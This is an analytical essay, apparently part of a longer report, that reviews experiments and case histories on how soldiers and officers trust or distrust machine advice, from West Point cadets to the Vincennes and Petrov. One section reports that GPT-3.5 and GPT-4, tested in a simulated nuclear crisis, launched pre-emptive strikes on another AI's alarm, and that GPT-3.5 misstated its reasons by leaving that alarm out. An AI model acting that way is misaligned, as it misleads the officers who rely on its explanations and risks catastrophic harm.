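### Fewer wrong answers from West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that assumption. They had 236 West Point cadets complete the task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

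The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in harder rounds might have had no way to check the recommendation. They recorded automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, and algorithm aversion when a participant rejected a correct recommendation.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
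| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in the total | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of the total | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted rate, wrong-advice trials only | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of the total | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two rates of following wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 9.0% is 143 errors divided by all 1,592 trials, about half of which had correct advice. Dividing by only the 796 or so trials with wrong advice gives 18%. For the cadets, 20 errors in about 258 trials gives 8%. The adjusted rates also account for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, which changed them very little. The higher figures are the better guide to how much harm a bad recommendation might do.

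Even the adjusted rates probably understate how easily people gave up a right answer. The calculation used 870 trials, roughly the number expected if it included every easier round with wrong AI advice, except those of participants with missing answers. It therefore probably includes people who had already chosen the wrong answer on their own. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, the public gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the cadets about 10%. These are only rough estimates, because participants had less time and a worse view than during practice.

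The difference between the groups is fairly well supported, although the cadets made only 20 of these errors. Each participant completed several trials, and a person who follows one wrong recommendation may be likely to follow another. When Kahn and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

### The advice people seemed to ignore

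Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. They base this on each group rejecting right advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure may be misleading.

The paper describes its analysis as covering AI advice that contradicted a person's first answer in the easier rounds. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of them, or 1,580. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about 520 of them with AI advice. These counts are very close to the reported totals of 1,592 and 516, but the totals should have been about half as large if the researchers had kept only the disagreements. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies which trials the totals include.

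If the paper's counts of algorithm aversion include every easier round with AI advice, many of the cases counted as rejections were agreements. The cadets would have received correct advice about 258 times, and the paper counts 229 of those cases as algorithm aversion. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong at least 89% of the time, but they were right 77% of the time. More likely, a cadet often identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI gave the same answer, and kept it. Under this count, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly without help would score about 50% for algorithm aversion.

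The totals would also fit a count of disagreements across all ten rounds, easier and harder. In that case, the 45% would consist of real rejections, and the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 44% of the disagreements, which is possible because the harder rounds hid an entire feature. However, the paper states that the analysis used only the easier rounds. Only the trial-by-trial data can show which count the researchers used, and without those data the 45% is poor evidence of how often people ignored good advice.

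A corrected figure might not measure aversion to algorithms either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves. The cadets' other results suggest that this was common, because cadets switched their answers about as rarely for a human analyst (6.1% of trials) as for an AI (6.5%).

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) provides better evidence that people neglect useful machines. In its experiment, 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. The researchers compared people's performance with the best they could have achieved with the aid, so a participant who was right from the start would not have counted as averse to it.

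The West Point paper also gives two sets of switching rates. In its summary statistics tables, the public switched in 23% of trials with advice and the cadets in 14%. In the text, the rates are about half as high, at 11.6% and 6.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The cadets switched about 60% as often as the public in both sets, so the comparison between the groups holds, but neither set is a safe basis for predicting how often cadets would change their minds.

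### Training and other explanations

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including instruction about AI, made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. West Point teaches all cadets basic skills for working with AI, and its theme for the academic year before the experiment was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. Asked whether AI is generally more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Yet the cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it.

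The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched almost equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Officers should care about testing, and West Point's teaching aims to produce this difference. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, and relying on a claim about testing would protect the cadets only if the claim were true.

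The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers did not train anyone and had no group of cadets without the training. They say in the paper that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

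One result counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. When Kahn and colleagues held the other measured factors constant, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If AI classes explained the cadets' success, their scores on the index should have at least partly predicted it. However, the analysis assumed that any effect was linear, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. The relevant training may also have had nothing to do with AI. Cadets practise making decisions under pressure, which might help them stick to what they have seen.

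A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can recognize a friendly aircraft by its tail and wings have a reason to reject a label that says otherwise. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a large gap between the groups. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment probably accounted for only part of the difference in ability.

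Effort may explain some of the rest. The researchers emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 volunteered and finished in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The cadets who took part may have been more diligent or more interested in AI than those who did not. They may also have tried harder than members of the public at a task that resembled their future work. Closer attention would raise their practice scores and reduce their errors without changing how they regarded machines.

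The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to account for. The public took part in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most of the public would still be near the start of the learning curve. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to the greater use of AI since 2022. By 2025, many people of the cadets' age would have seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, and that experience could have made them cautious whether or not they attended West Point. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of the date from that of the academy, because the two groups were never surveyed in the same year.

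The comparison group also came from nine countries, while the cadets attended an American academy. The researchers matched the groups by age and university education but not by nationality. A fairer test would give the task to new cadets before their training, assign half at random to take a course on AI first, and then retest everyone at the same time. If the course works, the cadets who took it should follow wrong advice less often than the others and right advice at least as often.

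Even a successful course of that kind might not reduce omission errors, just as Skitka's warning to her students did not. The aircraft task could not measure these errors, because participants either received a recommendation or had no further decision to make. The task also counted calling a friendly aircraft hostile the same as calling a hostile one friendly, although the first mistake could lead an officer to kill his own side's crew. The stakes may well change how people treat the machine. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes strike experiments with Israeli military personnel in which aversion to the algorithm was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high.

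## Experiments on approving strikes and judging nuclear alarms

The West Point cadets only had to say whose aircraft they saw, but in other experiments people decided whether to kill on the basis of a machine's output. One study had Israeli military personnel approve or refuse strikes and found them reluctant to follow the machine. Another had Australian cadets fire at figures on a screen and found no effect. A third had 113 people, most without relevant expertise, choose whether to launch nuclear weapons, and found that they relied on the machine too much. The results differ partly because the researchers compared the machine's advice with different things.

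### Strikes proposed by a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants considered intelligence about a target, which came either from the system or from human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve a strike. The scenarios differed in how much harm to civilians the strike was likely to cause.

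*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from a machine. The difference was especially clear when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found "no evidence of automation bias in this context", but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets, and he argues that they rarely have evidence for it.

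A commenter on Schneier's post about the paper reported from its tables that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Participants' certainty about their decisions varied with their technological literacy.

The wider gap at high collateral damage could come from a special distrust of machines when lives are at stake, or from a mild doubt that stays constant. Suppose a participant thinks the human officers identify targets correctly 90% of the time and the system 80% of the time. When few civilians are at risk, he approves any strike with at least a 50% chance of hitting a genuine target, so he approves proposals from both. When many civilians are at risk, he requires an 85% chance and approves only the human officers' proposals, even though his opinion of the system hasn't changed.

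His doubt might also be justified, and then refusing the system's proposals would not be algorithm aversion. To show aversion, an experimenter would have to give participants good reason to believe that the system is at least as accurate as the officers.

### Whether the experiments could have found automation bias

In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, the University of Haifa asked whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI or rely more on human assessments. The experiments answer that question, but people who prefer human advice can still believe a machine more than they should.

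Suppose the system proposes 100 strikes, 40 of which name the wrong building. If participants approved 90% of human officers' proposals and 80% of the system's, they would refuse only 20 of the system's proposals and so approve at least 20 of the mistaken ones. If the approval rates were 30% and 20%, the gap would still be ten percentage points, but participants might approve none of the mistaken ones. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give the direction of the gap but not the approval rates, so readers can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

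To find automation bias, the researchers would also have needed some wrong proposals that participants could recognise as wrong. Shereshevsky describes experiments that varied the source of the information, the expected harm to civilians and the amount of detail, but he mentions no such proposals. If there were none, nobody could have made this kind of commission error, and the lack of evidence for automation bias would be expected.

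The decision to approve a strike also combines two judgements, whether the target is genuine and whether destroying it is worth the harm to bystanders. A participant could accept the system's identification without checking it and still refuse the strike because a family lives next door. The researchers would record a refusal, even though he had relied entirely on the system to identify the target.

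The effect of added detail is also ambiguous. The gap could close because participants approved more of the system's strikes, fewer of the human officers', or both. Shandler and colleagues report in their abstract that features explaining the system's output made people evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. If so, extra detail should increase approval of sound proposals and reduce approval of unsound ones. If it only made the system seem more credible, approval of both would rise. The students Dzindolet studied relied more on their aid after an explanation of its errors, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

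The gap that "disappeared" may not have been exactly zero. If about 1,000 people took part in each experiment, half with each source, and each made one decision, an estimate of zero could be off by about six percentage points in either direction. According to the commenter on Schneier's post, only the second experiment included the explanatory data, three items for each target. If so, different samples saw the two levels of detail, and other differences between the samples could account for some of the change.

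The study is fairly good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's intelligence to a colleague's. It had a large sample of people who know the setting, and it gave them a realistic screen. The pressures of a targeting cell are harder to reproduce in an experimental survey. They include the fatigue and demand for targets that RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists among the likely reasons for reported checks of under a minute.

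Shereshevsky worries more about the volume of targets than about automation bias. He contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the first list and only 45% of the second, they would approve about 8,200 strikes instead of 90. He says the argument is theoretical and the numbers are illustrative, but with any similar increase in targets from software, an army could become much more sceptical of each proposal and still strike far more often.

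### Australian cadets and labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study funded by the Australian Army, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested advice that was sometimes visibly wrong, which the Israeli study seems to have left out. In a 2023 pilot simulation, participants did not always take the AI tool's data into account. The researchers then designed a more controlled experiment and ran it in August and September 2024 with 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

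Each cadet played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. He watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadet was ordered to fire only if he positively identified hostile intent. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the stranger posed a genuine threat, and holding fire as correct if the stranger carried only a camera or phone.

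Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and words around objects, like those added by software that recognises weapons and vehicles, and the words were either right or wrong. The researchers varied the labels independently of what the stranger was holding, so they could test whether right labels helped and wrong ones hurt.

Neither had a statistically significant effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw and gave the labels little weight, partly because the briefing had said the labels could be wrong.

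The cadets' eyes served them badly in one series. The researchers published the coefficients of their statistical model, and if it is of the usual logistic type, those coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions, with the other factors at their average:

| Clip | Image quality | Stranger armed | Stranger unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a cabin | Higher | 93% | 29% |
| Leaving a cabin | Lower | 82% | 14% |
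| Walking past | Higher | 96% | 94% |
| Walking past | Lower | 98% | 87% |

On these figures, the cadets shot about seven in ten of the people who came out of the cabin with a camera, even when the picture was relatively clear. A label reading "camera" could have prevented many of these mistakes, but it made no measurable difference. In the walking-past clips, the cadets were nearly always right, so correct labels could hardly help. Incorrect labels could have misled them but apparently did not.

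The experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter in combat. The researchers split its 972 decisions among four statistical models. For the clearer cabin clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, with a standard error of 0.21 on the model's scale. A correct label could therefore have changed the share of people with cameras who were spared from 29% to anywhere between about 22% and 38%. At the upper end, it would have saved nine more of every 100.

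Ignoring the labels may also have been sensible. Across the full set of clips, as many labels were wrong as right, so they were no more informative than the advice in the aircraft task. The cadets had heard that the tool was fallible and could see the object for themselves, so if they noticed a few errors, they had good reason to stop reading the labels. An army that plans to buy such a tool would find it more useful to know whether cadets would also ignore a label that was right 98 times in 100.

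### A nuclear alarm that the other evidence did not support

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a computer's warning of American missiles was real. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports an experiment modelled on Petrov's dilemma. The 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to launch first. The indicators ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in enemy communications.

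Tao assigned people to three conditions. The control group saw only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In one of the AI groups, the assessments were roughly right all four times, while in the other, one of the four greatly overestimated the risk in a calm situation.

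In the last crisis the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had always been right, 11 of 35 (31.4%) launched the strike, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) in the control group and 4 of 44 (9.1%) among those who had seen the AI fail. The first group's launch rate was about 23 percentage points higher than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41, so the direction of the difference is reasonably well supported but its size is very uncertain.

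This experiment does have the feature that automation bias requires, since contrary evidence was on the screen. Participants also knew that the AI had based its assessment entirely on the same 25 indicators, so it had no data that they could not see. But they had only about four seconds per indicator, and reading the AI's report cut into that time. Some may also have thought that a trained model could see a pattern they had missed. Four correct assessments are weak evidence for this belief, since a system that is right only half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row right.

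The participants seem to have acted mainly on what the AI led them to believe. Those with the consistently reliable AI raised their own estimates of the danger, and across the experiment, participants' estimates predicted whether they would launch or wait in 89.2% of cases. They were about equally likely to launch or wait when they put the chance of attack near 61%. This fits misplaced belief better than blind obedience, although the decisions were easy to predict because most were to wait.

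Almost 70% of the people whose AI had always been right still refused its recommendation. Tao reports automation bias relative to people who had no advice, while Shandler and colleagues compared machine advice with human advice and found aversion to the machine's. Both findings could be true of the same population. Suppose that, in a crisis, 10% of people would launch with no advice, 30% on a machine's advice and 40% on a human officer's. An experimenter who left out the human officer would report that the machine tripled the rate of launches, while one who left out the group without advice would report that people distrust machines.

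Tao acknowledges the missing group and notes that a human analyst's assessment might have swayed participants just as much. If so, the thesis would have measured a general willingness to accept expert advice. An experiment with all three groups would not be difficult to run and could distinguish this willingness from deference to machines in particular.

Tao takes the low launch rate in the group that saw the AI fail as a sign that one failure in training restored critical judgement. But that failure was a false alarm, the same kind of mistake the AI seemed to make in the final crisis, so participants may have learned only to discount its alarms. The experiment had no crisis in which the AI was right to raise the alarm and the indicators looked calm, so it could not distinguish people who ignore every alarm after one false one from people who had learned to weigh the evidence.

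Of the participants, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, 9% had a military affiliation and 7% knew a good deal about nuclear security. Tao gives reasons why real decision-makers might defer less or more than the participants did. They would probably take more care with millions of lives at stake, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under greater stress, their system might analyse thousands of indicators that no person could review in time, and they might have watched it work correctly for years instead of four times.

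### Language models in the same crisis

Tao also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI assessment, neither model launched in the final crisis. After four accurate assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Far stronger models have since replaced both, and Tao did not test whether rewording the instructions would change the results. Ten runs of one model with one prompt are also a weaker basis for generalising than answers from ten different people.

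GPT-3.5's stated reasons were unreliable. In five of its nine launches, its explanation left out the AI assessment and described the early-warning data as alarming, although it had never launched on those data alone. An officer who read only the explanation would conclude that the sensors had shown signs of an attack.

A model can defer to another system's alarm, as people do. If a military used one model's output as input to another, an officer might therefore count one warning twice. Tao recommends running such systems in parallel, without letting them exchange outputs, and training them differently so that they are less likely to fail together.

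### Trust on a questionnaire

Researchers have also used conjoint surveys to study what would make senior US officers trust AI in strategic decisions. In these surveys, they vary several features of an imaginary system at once and work out from the answers how much each feature matters. The features have included the level of command at which the military uses the AI and the kind of oversight it has.

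The answers measure attitudes, and the same officers may act differently when they receive a recommendation. An officer might say that he trusts a system more when a person oversees it, but do little checking when he is the one overseeing it. If everyone who uses the system trusts it because they assume that someone else has checked, oversight could raise trust without making the system any safer. Skitka found that pairs of students caught no more of the machine's errors than students working alone, which suggests that this risk is real.

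Enthusiasm about AI is also a poor predictor of who will follow its wrong advice. The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Deciding whether to approve a strike in an experiment is closer to real behavior than rating one's trust, because the participant has to accept or reject a specific proposal. However, participants do not face the blame that may follow a real mistake.

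## Case histories of crews and warning officers

Officers at real consoles face blame for serious mistakes. After such a mistake, investigators collect displays, orders and testimony to establish who knew what, and when. Their files describe pressures that no experiment has reproduced, but the files cover only a handful of events, and the investigators already knew the outcome of each event when they began.

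### Patriot missiles in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They queried the target electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

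The software had compared the target's flight path with criteria for hostile missiles. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simple identification check that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but it also thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's transponder without alerting the aircrew. If the failure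 affected every mode, having the codes would not have saved the aircraft.

The crew's decision hardly meets the strict definition of automation bias, because the crew could have obtained contrary evidence only by waiting. The board judged that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile turns away may not survive. The Army had also trained these soldiers to engage early, trust the system and recognise generic threats, but not to recognise false alarms. The shootdown is therefore better evidence of a dangerous combination of software and training than of bias in the crew.

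The official accounts placed the blame differently. The British board named eight contributory factors, and defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command emphasised the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Register (2004) quoted a British description of "inexperienced US troops", but the Ministry of Defence summary describes the crew as fully trained.

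On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier in an F/A-18. According to *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the military analyst Paul Scharre, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. If this account is right, nobody accepted a recommendation to shoot. The last human decision was to ready the launchers, and the people involved seem not to have realised that the system would then fire.

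In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter bombed the system's radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports this, citing a summary by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The panel still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

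According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The panel could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem properly.

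John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, put more weight on training. Kahn and colleagues quote his description of operators biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He argued that a semi-automatic system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. His argument usefully corrects the panel's advice, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say. A greater role would have helped them only if they also had better information or more practice at doubting the label.

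The Army made automatic the default setting because, as its 2002 manual noted, a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide. But in 2003 Patriot crews faced a small number of Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft made tens of thousands of flights through the same airspace. Even a very low rate of misidentification could produce several false targets for each real one. The setting was designed for a heavy missile attack and suited these conditions poorly, however well the operators understood the software.

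### USS Vincennes in 1988

The US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. Tapes from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, recorded the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2018 article in a naval magazine, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the claim that the aircraft was climbing, but not the claim that Aegis identified it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever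 advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. He called such identification "a matter for human judgment".

Operators who selected the aircraft on a console saw its track number, identity label, course, speed, altitude and transponder codes. The speed and altitude came from radar and the aircraft's own signals, but the crew entered the identity label themselves. They first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing instructions required for every aircraft that took off from Iran, and later changed the label to F-14. The investigation records no display that labelled it an airliner. The system did show that the aircraft was transmitting code 6760 in Mode III. Airliners use this mode, but military aircraft can too, so the signal did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

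The table compares the ship's recordings with what happened in its control room. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Recorded range and altitude | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reports an F-14 to headquarters; another officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
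| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Within the minute, reports of falling altitude reach the captain |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

The F-14 label came from a separate readout, which showed code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The crew associated this code with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed the readout at the airport, shared by civil and military aircraft, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. He believed the readout but attributed the code to the wrong aircraft. The main system never recorded a Mode II code from the airliner. Unusual atmospheric conditions probably carried the signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground.

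The altitude mistake was different because the crew neglected what the machine showed. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The air-warfare officer's console would have shown that it was climbing, but he passed the report on to the captain. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about his subordinates. The captain was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats and relied on him. The captain's large screens could not show live altitude, and he fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the threat.

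Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack, especially after intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport, and the aircraft was flying directly towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied only on the data from his combat system, he might not have fired.

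Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, such as the petty officer confusing range with altitude. The timeline in the US Department of Defense report suggests another, that the crew may have looked up the airliner's old track number and seen a different aircraft's data. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the US ships' linked computers then changed the number to 4131. At 06:51 a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. About a minute later, someone on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not exclude confusion over 4474. The match in speed may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the renumbering contributed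 to an error that the inquiry attributed to stress.

Another US ship, the frigate Sides, was about 18 miles away and offers a rough comparison. One of its sailors read the aircraft's altitude and transponder code and judged it to be a civilian pilgrimage flight. The ship's captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and decided the aircraft was not a threat. But the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it, so its officers had less reason to fear a mistake.

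A recent attack had also added to the fear of waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked an American frigate, the Stark, by mistake. The Navy then revised its rules to emphasise that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. This made firing too late seem worse than firing too soon, and the captain of the Vincennes mentioned the Stark among his concerns.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, citing leaks, that the blame had fallen on the operators instead of Aegis. But the large screen, which did not show live altitude, was also part of the system. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Officials promised to modify the displays and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

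### False alarms of nuclear attack

A warning officer's mistake about a nuclear attack could cause far more deaths than the mistake by the captain of the Vincennes did. On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon, at NORAD (the joint US and Canadian air-defence command), and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Data for a test or exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

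The command centres' displays agreed, but they all showed output from the same computer, so their agreement added no evidence. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations that supplied the original data. None had detected a launch, and the officers called off the alert within minutes.

On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's screens showed no attack, and the numbers on screens elsewhere changed with no sensible pattern. Officers found nothing in the sensor data. The alarm recurred on 6 June, and engineers traced it to a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two.

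Both times, the officers could check sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment. They also had little reason to expect an attack, since neither alarm came during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers. The first false alarm probably made them more suspicious of the second. They took the warnings seriously enough to start engines and launch aircraft, which they could reverse, but they looked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

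Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when the computer reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, and Petrov had little to check it against. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon, and the staff watching the satellite images could not see a launch. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The radars later detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

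Petrov explained in later interviews that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. A warning of five missiles was weak evidence of an attack, because a real attack would probably have involved many more. But the tension between the superpowers made an attack more plausible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, killing 269 people, and an officer who thought war was near might have passed on the same warning as genuine.

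Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong, because the United States might have launched a few missiles by accident or fired a small number at Soviet command posts to prepare for a larger attack. He later said that he had been far from certain. Both Petrov and the Vincennes crew gave a belief about the enemy's plans more weight than the data on a screen, but only Petrov's belief was correct.

The story rests largely on what Petrov and his former commander said years later. The false alarm is well established, but Petrov may not have remembered his exact thoughts accurately, just as the pilots remembered signs of fire that were never there. He also had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, officers above him would still have had to decide whether to believe it, and nobody knows what they would have done.

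### The KGB's index of relative strength

Petrov's computer reported an event that other sensors could confirm or contradict within minutes. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a computer model that estimated the strength of the Soviet Union relative to the United States, which was much harder to check. Most public information about the model comes from a secret report that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wrote in 1990. The US government released the report in 2015.

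According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into one number. It fixed American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength on the same scale. Soviet officials reportedly considered 60 a safe score and thought a score below 40 would leave their country dangerously inferior. In 1984 the score was about 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, reportedly received the results once a month.

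The index measured Soviet strength relative to American strength, not the probability of an attack. A reader who treated a low score as a warning of war also had to believe that the United States would attack once it was strong enough, and the model could not test that belief. Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score could also fall when nothing in the Soviet Union had changed. If American strength grew by 12.5% and Soviet strength stayed the same, the Soviet score would drop from 45 to 40.

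A Politburo member also had no way to check the score comparable to an officer checking a radar label against an aircraft's altitude. The score depended on weights that someone had to choose, and different weights could have moved it across a threshold. Accurate data on tanks or factories would not have settled how much each should count towards national strength, and only a war could have shown whether 45 was right.

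Some of the intelligence that reached Moscow was biased too. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Its officers watched for signs such as blood drives and lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. The search and the computer model were connected but distinct, although popular accounts often treat them as one system. It is not clear how much the officers' reports affected the model's score.

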